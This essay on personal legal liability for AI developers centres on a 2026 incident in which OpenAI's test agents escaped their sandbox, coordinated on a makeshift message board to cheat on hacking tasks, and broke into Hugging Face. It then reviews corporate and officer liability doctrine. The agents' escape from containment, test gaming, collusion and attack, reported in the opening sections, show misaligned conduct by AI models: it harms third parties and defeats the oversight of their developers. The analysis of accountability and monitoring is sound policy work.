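# Does Holding a Named Person Legally Responsible Change How AI Developers Behave?

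## What it means to name a person who answers for an AI system

Regulation has long made named individuals answer for what their companies do. A finance chief signs the accounts, a bank tells its regulator which manager runs which business, and in some countries a chief executive can go to prison after a death at work. Lawmakers now want to do the same with AI developers, meaning the companies that train AI models or control their training, testing and release. Supporters expect a company to be more careful when a named person faces personal consequences, while critics expect it to find somebody to blame and carry on as before. No study has yet tested which group is right about AI developers.

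An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to name the person who answers for an AI system. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It gave hacking puzzles to thousands of AI agents, which are models that act on a computer by themselves, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed the attack, and most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company did not intend to release.

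OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before this. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it and the tests resumed, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. By OpenAI's account, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators linked it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

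Other accounts of the discovery differ. Kelly's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI had no idea until it saw Hugging Face's announcement. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, states that the company claimed to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. The discrepancy matters because personal blame usually depends on what somebody knew and when, and here even the date the company found out is in dispute.

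METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risk, investigated what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards and of its own inquiry, so their work leaves open which people failed to stop the agents. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its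 agents. In October it was still reviewing some 50 petabytes of data, and Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found.

### Who could take the blame

OpenAI is the obvious candidate to answer for the attack on Hugging Face, since it chose the test, ran it with reduced safeguards and stood to gain from the results. If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would be liable, as eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* points out. US law makes a company answer for what its employees do within their job and partly for its benefit, a rule called respondeat superior. But an AI agent is not an employee. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also requires intent, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* stresses that no human at OpenAI intended the attack. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026)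 treats the company's exposure under that statute as an open question.

Few people at OpenAI can have more influence than its chief executive, Sam Altman, over how much it spends on safety and how fast it moves. The Florida Attorney General, in a separate suit over ChatGPT, alleges that he has "personally directed" that product's design, safety policies and deployment. But he could direct policy without knowing about a particular test, so a prosecutor would have to prove that he knew about it or find an offence that does not require that knowledge.

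A head of safety has the title that best fits the harm, which is a reason to be suspicious of naming them, because we can't tell from the title alone whether they could have halted a test. After the incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Presumably the rules in force in July were less clear.

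The engineer who started the test was the person closest to the harm and probably had the least say over it. Running without the usual protections was company practice, so an engineer who followed that procedure did what the employer wanted. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that it left the protections off to estimate the most its models could do.

It is also possible that nobody is legally responsible for harm an AI system causes. Just Security explains that prosecutors must show knowing participation to convict someone as an accomplice, and that generative AI can do harm without any clearly blameworthy individual. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in Britain's 1990 computer crime statute, which may not cover a person who negligently or recklessly releases an AI system that does harm. Hugging Face's chief executive,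 Clement Delangue, said that his company would not take legal action for the time being.

Someone at OpenAI may have been able to prevent the attack even if there is a gap in the statutes. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* treats these as separate questions and argues that a developer can be responsible for what its models do even when it does not fully control them.

### The figurehead and the accountable officer

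From here on, "figurehead" means a person whom a law or company names as responsible but who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent the harm. "Accountable officer" means a person with the same responsibility who has the authority, budget and information to prevent it.

Suppose a law had required OpenAI to name someone in April 2026 as responsible for the safety of its internal tests. The leader of the team that saw the odd behaviour in May would have known about it but perhaps had no authority over the cybersecurity tests in July. One of the leaders who handled the July outage would have had control but, by OpenAI's account, would not have known what the other team had seen. However able and conscientious, either person would have been a figurehead, because the knowledge and the power were in different parts of the company.

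That spring, an accountable officer would have needed the authority to refuse to start a test or stop one already running, money to monitor it, and knowledge of the May observation. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. It ran the software on much of its other work but not on these tests. When OpenAI later tried its current version on the records, it found that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. In a separate test built after the incident, running the models with ChatGPT's instructions and controls could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

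The choice of tasks mattered too. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Somebody with authority over the test could have dropped those 198 tasks or given the agents an acceptable way to give up.

OpenAI calculated these figures itself, with hindsight, and the outside investigators had no mandate to check how well its safeguards would have worked. The figures still make it likely that a person with real authority could have prevented the harm. If no safeguard could have stopped the agents, anyone OpenAI named would have been a figurehead, regardless of their formal authority.

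### Four kinds of legal blame

"Responsible" can mean several things in law, and they frighten people to very different degrees.

To convict someone of a crime, the state must prove its case to a high standard, usually including a guilty state of mind. An individual can go to prison and keeps a criminal record, while a company can only be fined or made to follow a court's orders, though those orders can be substantial. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) notes that a court can have a model withdrawn, or put a convicted company on probation and make it build a compliance programme under supervision.

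A regulator's fine is easier to impose than a criminal penalty because the agency normally has less to prove, and often doesn't have to show that anyone meant to do wrong. The agency can fine the company, an individual or both. A fine on an individual may hurt, but their employer may be willing to pay it where the law allows.

Civil damages go to the victim and roughly match the victim's loss, but they depend on a victim who wants to sue. Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry. That choice could leave a court with no claim to hear. Slabe also objects that damages move money between two parties without marking the conduct as wrong.

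A ban from office stops a person from serving as a director or holding a regulated post. British courts can disqualify a company director for up to 15 years, and US courts can bar people from running public companies. A ban can end a person's career without a prison sentence, and an employer cannot serve it in their place.

The same label of "accountable person" can therefore carry a possible prison term under one law and a reimbursable fine under another.

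### Fear or cover

One argument for naming a person is that a company cannot be imprisoned and has no personal reputation to lose. When a court fines a company, the shareholders pay, including those who bought their shares after the offence, and the manager who cut the testing budget may have left long ago with a bonus. A named officer cannot pass a prison sentence on to the shareholders. Supporters also expect naming someone to change how information moves between teams. A person who might stand trial over a test has a strong reason to ask other teams what they found, but hardly anyone has that reason when everyone shares responsibility.

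The opposing claim is that naming a person protects the company. On this view, the company appoints an officer, pays a salary that reflects the risk, and shows the appointment to regulators and juries as proof of its care. The people who set release dates continue to do so, perhaps with less worry because someone else can be blamed. The officer, who cannot delay a release, protects himself by filing many warnings or by avoiding learning about problems. If this is right, naming a person can be worse than naming nobody, because a prosecutor with a convenient defendant has less reason to pursue the company.

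Both accounts are plausible, but the hopeful one mostly describes an accountable officer and the cynical one a figurehead. The disagreement is about which of the two a legal rule tends to produce once a company's lawyers have had time to respond to it, and whether lawmakers can make the company give that person power along with the title.

Naming a person may also be unnecessary. Slabe argues that convicting the company already puts shareholders' money and officers' careers and reputations at risk. If so, naming an individual defendant adds less than supporters suppose. But Slabe reasons from how companies work and offers no measurements of how strongly officers feel this effect.

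### What would count as a change

To settle any of this, one has to know what more careful conduct would look like from the outside. Five things would count:

- A delayed release. The developer holds back a model, or a stage of its training, because a safety test is unfinished or went badly. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of one type on hold after the July incident.
- More money for testing, including staff and computing power. The fair comparison is with what the developer spends on making its models more capable, since a safety budget that only keeps pace with everything else shows very little.
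- Tighter containment of models under test, such as firmer isolation from the internet and monitoring that covers internal tests as well as public products.
- Earlier reporting. Five days passed between Hugging Face's public notice and OpenAI's, the interval that gives Cameron, in *The five-day gap*, his title. Counting from the observation in late May, the delay was closer to eight weeks.
- A cancelled project. Outsiders will often miss this one, because companies seldom announce what they decided not to build. IANS mentions reports in September that OpenAI had dropped a planned model release after tests.

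Each of these takes time or money or embarrasses the developer, so they are worth watching. None of them alone proves that personal liability works. OpenAI acted after a public scandal and under pressure from several state governments, and it might have done the same if no officer had faced personal liability. To credit a rule that names a person, one would need to know what the developer would have done without it.

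The list leaves out new titles and documents because they are easy to create, and because a developer that has become more careful will appoint a safety officer and write a policy, but so will one that wants protection from blame. OpenAI already had an incident response plan in July, and its agents still ran uncontrolled for days. California's attorney general also alleges that the company did not follow its own internal policies.

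Under one of OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive the most severe kind of alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On paper, this gives a fairly junior person power over an expensive piece of research. To tell whether staff can use that power in practice, we would need a record of the runs they paused, including a few that turned out to be harmless, and of what happened afterwards to the people who paused them.

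## What the law can already do to the company

A law that names a responsible person adds to what the state and victims can already do to the company. It adds little if the developer already faces serious consequences, but the named officer may be the only one at risk if the developer faces almost none.

Civil law already gives victims and state governments some power over AI developers. Hugging Face could probably have sued OpenAI for the cost of repairing its systems. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer-protection laws on 24 August 2026, after 15 states had demanded records and tighter controls, and California has since sued. Reporting rules helped less. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that arguably none of the new state AI statutes required anyone to report the attack. Criminal law is the state's most severe tool, but judges and legislators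 designed it around human offenders.

### How a company commits a crime

Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, US federal law can hold a company criminally liable for what its employees do. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). In 1904 the railroad's published price for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds for most of the period covered by the case. Its traffic managers privately agreed to refund enough to bring the price down to 18 cents, because a Detroit dealer might otherwise have shipped by water. The Elkins Act of 1903 prohibited such rebates. The trial court fined Fred Pomeroy, the assistant traffic manager, $1,000 on each of six counts. It fined the railroad $18,000 on each, or $108,000 in all.

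The railroad's lawyers argued that neither the directors nor the shareholders had authorised the rebates, and that a company could not commit such a crime. Justice Day replied that civil law already made a company liable for harm an employee did on the job, even against express orders. He thought it only a small step to apply the same principle to crimes that consist of deliberately doing what a statute forbids. Because the railroad had given its traffic managers authority to set rates, the court attributed their knowledge and intentions to the railroad.

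To convict a company, a US prosecutor has to show that an employee committed the offence in the course of their job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. Good precautions do not excuse the company, which is one of Slabe's complaints about the rule.

English judges were much more reluctant to hold companies responsible for their employees' wrongdoing. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that the manager of a single supermarket was too junior for his failings to count as the company's. Lord Morris wrote, "We do not punish people in criminal courts for the misdeeds of others." Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, explains that under the resulting identification doctrine, a company was guilty of a crime involving fault only if a person who counted as the company itself, in practice a director,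 had committed it. In one corruption case, the managing director, a technical director and the manager of the housing division had all taken part. The Court of Appeal still quashed the company's conviction, because seniority alone did not make a person's acts the company's.

Parliament widened the doctrine in 2023. Under section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act, a company is guilty if a "senior manager" commits a listed economic crime while acting within the scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the business, or in deciding how to run it.

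The senior-manager rule was limited to a list of economic crimes for less than three years. Section 250 of the new Act extends it to every offence, according to CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The section came into force on 29 June, about a week before the attack on Hugging Face began. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) says the company has no compliance defence and can be guilty even when it was the victim of its manager's crime. A briefing on Mondaq adds that prosecutors don't have to show that the company knew about or approved the conduct. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) calls the extension arguably the most significant in a series of changes that have made companies easier to convict, and notes that the section went through Parliament quietly and unamended.

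Naming a responsible person could affect how this rule works. Horder complains that it is hard to tell who counts as a senior manager outside regulated sectors, where companies must designate them. A statute that made AI developers designate somebody might not settle the matter, because Osborne Clarke emphasises that real influence over decisions matters and a job title does not. An accountable officer with that influence would probably be a senior manager, whose crimes are also the company's. A figurehead probably would not be, so the figurehead's conviction might not make the company liable.

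### When an AI system does the act

To convict OpenAI of hacking Hugging Face, a US prosecutor would have to find something a human did, because an AI agent is not an employee. Staff started the tests and later let them resume, but no staff member broke into anybody's computer.

The prosecutor would also need to prove a guilty mind. A company has no mind of its own, so the court in 1909 attributed the railroad managers' state of mind to their company. But no human at OpenAI intended the attack, and the prosecutor could not attribute the AI agents' aims to the company because the law does not recognise a machine's state of mind.

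An English prosecutor would face the same problem, even if an English court agreed to hear the case. The 2026 Act extends the senior-manager rule to more offences, but the rule still requires a senior manager to commit the offence, and approving a test does not amount to hacking.

Prosecutors have a better chance with offences that require only recklessness, because they can use ignored warnings as evidence. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* discusses Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose two dogs killed a neighbour. She had heard repeatedly that the dogs were dangerous but still walked them unmuzzled, and a jury convicted her of murder and manslaughter. If OpenAI's agents had killed someone, a prosecutor could have argued that the staff who saw an agent reach the internet in May had a comparable warning.

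Prosecutors have had less success against manufacturers. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives knew about the design flaw and left it unfixed to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company or its engineers, but they charged the backup driver, whose attention had been on a streaming device.

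### Treating the AI as an employee

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would fix respondeat superior by dropping the assumption that a company can act only through human beings. In Slabe's summary of the proposal, an AI system's conduct would count as the company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. This one change would extend every offence that a company can commit to cover the conduct of its AI systems. Without some change of this kind, a company that replaces an employee with an AI system also removes a person whose crimes it would have been liable for.

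Proving a guilty mind would still be difficult. Diamantis would let courts infer it from patterns of harmful conduct, but Slabe doubts that prosecutors could easily prove a pattern, given how complex and expensive METR says such an investigation would be. It is also unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would count as a pattern, because seven hundred agents took part but worked together in a single episode. OpenAI's lawyers could also dispute both of Diamantis's conditions by arguing that the company had lost control of the agents and that their cheating spoiled the test. I expect a court would reply that OpenAI had built the agents and chosen the test, but Diamantis's proposal does not guarantee that answer.

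Slabe mainly objects that the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt, just as they do not when an employee commits the crime. A developer that monitored every test would be as guilty as one that monitored none, although it would presumably have fewer incidents.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum post, makes a similar proposal, and the replies raise further doubts. One commenter compared the proposal to treating a dog's owner as if the owner had deliberately bitten the victim. Another thought prosecutors would seldom use the power, since they rarely charge a company over a single offence by a junior employee. These are laypeople's arguments, but I think the point about prosecutors is good. If it is right, treating the AI as an employee would give the company no more to fear than a junior employee's crime does now, which may not be much.

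### Convicting the company for failing to prevent harm

Slabe would convict the developer for its own carelessness, without looking for an offender inside it. The proposal is modelled on Britain's failure-to-prevent offences, which already cover bribery, tax evasion and fraud. Under section 199 of the 2023 Act, if a person associated with a large organisation commits fraud to benefit it, the organisation is guilty too, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. It only has to prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely than not.

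Horder would like Parliament to extend the approach to serious crime in general. That alone would not solve the problem with AI, because a person must still commit the fraud or pay the bribe before the company can be guilty of failing to prevent it. Slabe's offence starts from the harm instead, and has two elements:

- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute. The prosecution does not have to show that the system knew or intended anything.
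- The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes using it internally as well as releasing it to the public.

The company then has a defence if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, materially assisting or encouraging such harm.

Given the Hugging Face facts, the test would count as deployment and the trial would be about OpenAI's precautions. Prosecutors could ask about the missing monitoring software and the May warning that never reached the people handling the July outage. Slabe puts the burden of proof on the company because the company has the evidence.

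The defence could also discourage scapegoating. Horder argues that when a company can defend itself by showing it had sound procedures, other companies have a reason to adopt them, and less reason to cover up an offence or put all the blame on one employee. A developer that sacked the engineer who started a test would still have to show that its own precautions were reasonable.

US federal law similarly makes it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 in a case about such a failure.

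Slabe gives no figure for the harm threshold, and the July attack might fall below it because OpenAI and Hugging Face contained the damage. A business that does harm with somebody else's model also appears to escape liability, because it did not develop the model.

It is also unclear what precautions are reasonable in such a young industry. A developer could try to satisfy a court with impressive policies, so the judge or jury would have to look at what staff actually did. If liability depends on what a company should have done about the risks it knew of, the company may prefer not to know about them. A commenter on the forum post made this argument against any rule that depends on negligence, because a developer that tests for dangers and finds some creates evidence against itself. Slabe's requirement of due diligence should help, since a company that avoided testing could hardly claim to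 have been diligent, but how much it helped would depend on how demanding the courts were.

Slabe concedes that offences like this rarely produce convictions, and says the purpose is to change how the industry behaves. Whether a threat that prosecutors rarely carry out can change behaviour depends on its expected penalty, which is the size of the punishment multiplied by the probability of receiving it.

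### Making the developer pay regardless of fault

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would have the law treat frontier AI development like keeping wild animals. The keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does, however good the cage was. According to Slabe, Weil's rule would have made OpenAI liable for any damage its agents caused in July, no matter how careful the company had been. This liability is civil, so it leads to damages rather than a criminal conviction.

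The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* puts a similar idea into a model bill for US states to adopt. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published it in July 2026. The bill covers developers of highly capable models that have done a training run using more than a set amount of computation, provisionally 10²⁶ operations. It makes them liable for catastrophic harm without proof of fault. Harm is catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

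The drafters also tried to stop developers from shifting their liability to others. Businesses that only use or resell a model are exempt, and a contract that makes them cover the developer's liability is void. Where several developers contributed to a model, a victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A developer that releases a model's weights, the files needed to run it, is liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm.

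Strict liability removes the reason to avoid testing, because a developer that did not know about a danger is as liable as one that did. It also spares victims from having to prove what went wrong inside a company whose work they cannot observe. Another justification, given in the bill's findings, is that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk of grave harm from these models.

As far as anyone has reported, the attack on Hugging Face fell far short of the bill's thresholds, so a developer could have many such incidents without owing anything under the bill. But a disaster could cost more than the developer owns, and the bill does not require insurance. A state attorney general could also seek civil penalties, but only up to $5 million per violation unless the harm involves critical infrastructure.

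Slabe has some sympathy for Weil's proposal where the aim is compensation. But Slabe objects that AI has far more beneficial uses than an activity like transporting nuclear waste, so penalising careful developers could deter valuable work. The objection to punishing careful developers is stronger in criminal law. The Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties, and Slabe thinks convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express.

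The bill is aimed at companies but might also apply to some individuals. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who controls the company through day-to-day managerial authority over how it develops, trains, evaluates or releases models. It excludes passive investors and board members without that authority. A founder who controls a company and personally runs its model development might therefore have to pay damages. This part of the definition would not cover a figurehead, because it depends on actual power.

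### Florida's proposal

In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products take part in crimes. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the proposal would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes such a product, including companies with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment and safety settings. State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* adds that it would also cover making a system available to users in Florida. Under the proposal, a business that only distributes a chatbot could face prosecution in Florida, whereas the Future of Life Institute would exempt it.

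The proposed sanctions are heavy fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of the company's business in the state. FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* describes suspension as a possibility in some cases after a conviction.

Uthmeier was responding to a different problem from the one at Hugging Face. His office is investigating ChatGPT's role in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which the accused gunman allegedly used it to plan. This case has a human suspect, but he was a customer. To convict OpenAI as his accomplice under existing law, prosecutors would generally have to show that it meant to further the crime.

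Just Security contrasts two cases that show how hard it is to hold a company criminally responsible for its customers' crimes. Federal prosecutors won convictions against executives of Backpage, a website whose staff had edited prostitution advertisements to get them past its own rules. Prosecutors also charged FedEx with continuing to ship drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but they dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given those pharmacies the same service as its other customers. A chatbot that answers a gunman's questions as it would anyone else's looks more like the FedEx case.

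It is unclear how far Florida would lower this bar. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that Uthmeier's office did not release a full text or specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. The law would change little if they had to prove that the company intended the crime, but if they had to prove nothing about its state of mind, a company could be guilty because a customer lied to its chatbot. Legislators will not consider the proposal before March 2027 unless the state calls a special session.

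Uthmeier acknowledged that nobody can jail a company. According to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, his office is also looking at what executives knew about the chatbots' behaviour and how involved they were.

### What a conviction adds, and who pays for it

Prosecuting a developer can be worthwhile even if it would have to pay damages anyway. A prosecutor can act when the victim, like Hugging Face, would rather not, though Slabe points out that a company that does not sue may still have recovered its losses without outsiders finding out. A contested trial would make the evidence about the developer's safeguards public. A conviction also condemns the conduct, and a developer that can easily afford a fine may care much more about a court order withdrawing its model.

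The usual objection to punishing a company is that it hurts the wrong people. In 1909, the railroad's lawyers argued that taking a company's money for its managers' crimes punished innocent shareholders. The court saw no good reason why a company that profits from a crime should escape punishment for it. This is a reasonable answer for people who held shares at the time, since they shared in the profits, but less so for people who bought later. It is weaker still for staff, since an employee who had nothing to do with a dangerous test, and may have gained nothing from the offence, could lose their job if a court suspended the business. Monitoring the company or withdrawing a single model would spare more of these people than a huge fine or a general suspension.

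The U.S. Supreme Court said it was public history that the government could not effectively enforce the laws against railway rebates while only individuals faced punishment, because the companies kept the benefit. This is modest evidence, since the court relied on reports from the railway regulator and did not measure anything. It still counts against any AI law that would hold a named officer responsible but not the developer. The Elkins Act kept managers liable by allowing prosecutors to charge them in the same indictment as the railroad, and Pomeroy was fined a total of $6,000.

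## When an individual officer can be convicted

Fred Pomeroy was easy to prosecute in one respect, because his own department had arranged the railroad's illegal rebates. An officer of an AI developer will rarely be so close to the illegal act. Whether that officer can still be convicted depends on what the prosecutor has to prove. The most demanding rule requires proof that the officer knowingly took part, while the least demanding requires little more than proof that the officer was in charge.

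To compare the rules, suppose the officer in charge of testing at an AI developer approves a hacking test, and the agents escape and attack another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Nobody predicted this. The officer could have required monitoring software for the test but didn't. Weeks earlier, another team saw an agent reach the internet but didn't tell the officer. Suppose also that a legislature has made such an attack an offence by the developer, which it may not be under existing law.

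### Taking part, or knowingly helping

An officer who commits a crime is guilty of it, and so is one who knowingly helps someone else commit it. Knowledge is hard to prove in any large company. In 2015 Sally Yates, then the US deputy attorney general, told federal prosecutors in a memo to pursue more individuals. She conceded in the memo that where many people share decisions, it can be hard to show that any one of them had the necessary knowledge and intent (Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues, 2018, *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*).

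The head of testing would almost certainly escape this charge, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the officer knew what the agents would do. Even if the offence required only recklessness, the prosecutor would have to prove that the officer knew of the danger. One email from the team that saw the agent reach the internet could therefore decide the case, so the easiest way for the officer to avoid conviction is not to receive such emails. Prosecutors alleged that after KV Pharmaceutical discovered it had made oversized morphine tablets, its chief executive told employees to write as little as possible about the problem.

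### Consent, connivance or neglect

Under section 37 of the UK's Health and Safety at Work Act, once a company has committed a safety offence, a court can also convict a director, manager or similar officer who consented to it, connived at it, or helped cause it through neglect. Because neglect is enough, a court can convict an officer who did not know about the offence. The senior-manager rule that Parliament extended in 2026 works in the opposite direction, making the company guilty as well when a senior manager commits a crime.

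According to the British Health and Safety Executive's guidance for inspectors, *Proceedings against director, manager, secretary or other similar officer*, consent and connivance both imply that the officer knew the facts and made a decision based on them. Neglect can cover an officer who did not know the facts but should have. Prosecutors can charge the officer alone, but they must still prove that the company committed an offence.

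Courts look at an officer's authority and give little weight to the job title. In *R v Boal*, a case about a similarly worded fire-safety law, an appeal court set aside the convictions of a bookshop manager who only ran the premises from day to day, saying the law was "not meant to strike at underlings". In *Armour v Skeen*, a court convicted a Scottish council's director of roads, who had failed to write a safety policy after the council told him to. He was not a director in the company-law sense, but he had a manager's authority.

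Section 37 covers health and safety, so an AI statute would have to borrow its wording. If it did, the head of testing would be at some risk of conviction. HSE has its inspectors ask whether the officer had effective control, ought to have known the circumstances, missed obvious steps or had earlier warnings. The officer controlled the test, and requiring the monitoring software was an obvious step. The fact that nobody predicted the attack would not help the officer much, because the prosecutor could argue that agents escaping from a hacking test was a foreseeable kind of accident, even if this particular attack was not. The earlier warning would be harder for the prosecutor to use, because the officer never received it. The prosecutor would have to persuade the court that a competent head of testing would have asked the other teams what they had seen.

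An officer who feared this charge would require the monitoring, ask the other teams and keep records of both. The officer would also write a policy, because the director of roads was convicted for not having one, though this is the easiest of these precautions and probably the least useful. The engineer who started the test could rely on *Boal*.

HSE also warns that badly judged prosecutions could lead directors and senior managers to refuse explicit responsibility for safety. That would leave an AI developer with the same scattered responsibility that let the July incident happen.

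### Breach of a duty to take reasonable steps

A prosecutor using section 37 has to prove that the company committed an offence. Under a reasonable-steps duty, the state can punish managers for failing to do what their role reasonably required, whatever the outcome. Britain applies a similar duty to senior bankers.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch (2019) begin with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. Prosecutors in that case could have looked for the people behind the program. Abbott and Sarch worry more about what they call Hard AI Crime, in which a machine does something criminal but no identifiable person has acted with criminal fault. They consider punishing the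 AI system itself and conclude that criminal law could allow this but should not. The law would have to treat the system as a legal person, which might confuse people about what AI is and gradually lead to AI systems acquiring rights.

Abbott and Sarch prefer to designate a Responsible Person for each AI system before anything goes wrong. In one version, anybody who creates or uses a system would have to register such a person, and operating a system without one would be a crime, much like driving without a licence. They doubt that this is practical because nobody can tell in advance which systems might do something criminal, so the register might have to include all of them, at a cost that could exceed the benefit. They suggest instead that, by default, the manufacturer or supplier would be responsible for a commercial product, and the owner for anything else, or failing that the developer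 or the user. The parties could agree in advance on somebody different, but a commercial supplier should not be able to pass the responsibility to its customers. The Responsible Person could itself be a company.

If the Responsible Person is an individual inside a company, Abbott and Sarch insist that it be an executive, so that the company cannot set up a junior employee as a "fall guy". They also want guilt to depend on the person's own conduct. Legislators would create duties to supervise the AI system, and the Responsible Person would commit a crime by breaching them negligently or recklessly.

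A prosecutor would then have to show what a competent head of testing would have done and that this one fell short. The agents' unexpected behaviour would hardly matter, because the officer could be guilty even if the agents had never escaped. To avoid conviction, the officer would have to do the job properly and be able to prove it. Nobody has settled what proper testing of such systems involves, so an officer might be tempted to collect paperwork instead of testing properly. Still, a court could start from the company's own practices. An officer at a company like OpenAI, which monitored much of its other work, would have to explain why the most dangerous tests were not monitored.

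The executive requirement solves only part of the figurehead problem. It rules out a junior scapegoat, but a head of safety can be an executive and still have no power to stop a test. The negligence requirement would protect that person, since it is hardly unreasonable to fail to do something impossible, but it would not make anyone who had the power liable instead.

### False certification

Certification requires a named officer to sign a statement that the company complies, with a penalty if the statement is false. The prosecutor may only need to prove that the statement was false, unless the statute also requires proof that the officer knew it was. Abbott and Sarch say that US executives can be strictly liable for false statements in some securities filings, although the criminal offence of certifying false accounts requires knowledge. Even when knowledge is required, a signature makes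 it harder for an officer to claim that nobody raised the subject with them.

In an extreme example from food safety, a salmonella outbreak traced to the Peanut Corporation of America killed nine people. Prosecutors presented evidence that its officers had fabricated certificates stating that products were safe, when tests had found contamination or nobody had done any tests. Prosecutors did not need any special doctrine about the officers' position to convict them of several felonies.

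Whether an officer of an AI developer can be convicted depends almost entirely on the wording of the statement they signed. Suppose the head of testing had certified that the company's models were safe. The escape would suggest that the statement was wrong, but the officer may have believed it, and lawyers could argue for months about what "safe" meant. If the officer had instead certified that monitoring covered every internal test, the statement would have been false when it was signed, whatever the agents did later. An officer asked to sign the second statement would have someone check it first. The company's lawyers would try to make the wording as narrow as possible, so legislators would do better to write it themselves.

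### Dotterweich, Park and the defence of powerlessness

Prosecutors have the least to prove under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which comes from US food and drug law. Under this doctrine, an officer who had the power to prevent certain public-welfare offences can be convicted of them without having known about them.

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. The charges arose from a single doctor's order, according to Gurney, Shapiro and Mays in *The Crime of Doing Nothing*. One drug contained an ingredient that the official formula no longer included, and another was weaker than its label stated. Dotterweich's only connection with the shipment was a general instruction to staff to fill doctors' orders. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted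 him on three counts. The trial court fined him $500 on each count, suspended payment of two of the fines and added 60 days' probation, according to UNODC's *USA v. Dotterweich*, an entry in a United Nations case database.

An appeal court reversed the conviction, but in 1943 the U.S. Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter wrote that everybody with "a responsible share" in the illegal shipment commits the offence. He reasoned that somebody had to bear the risk of bad drugs, and Congress had chosen the people who at least had a chance to find out about them rather than a helpless public. He declined to define which employees had a responsible share, and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to decide.

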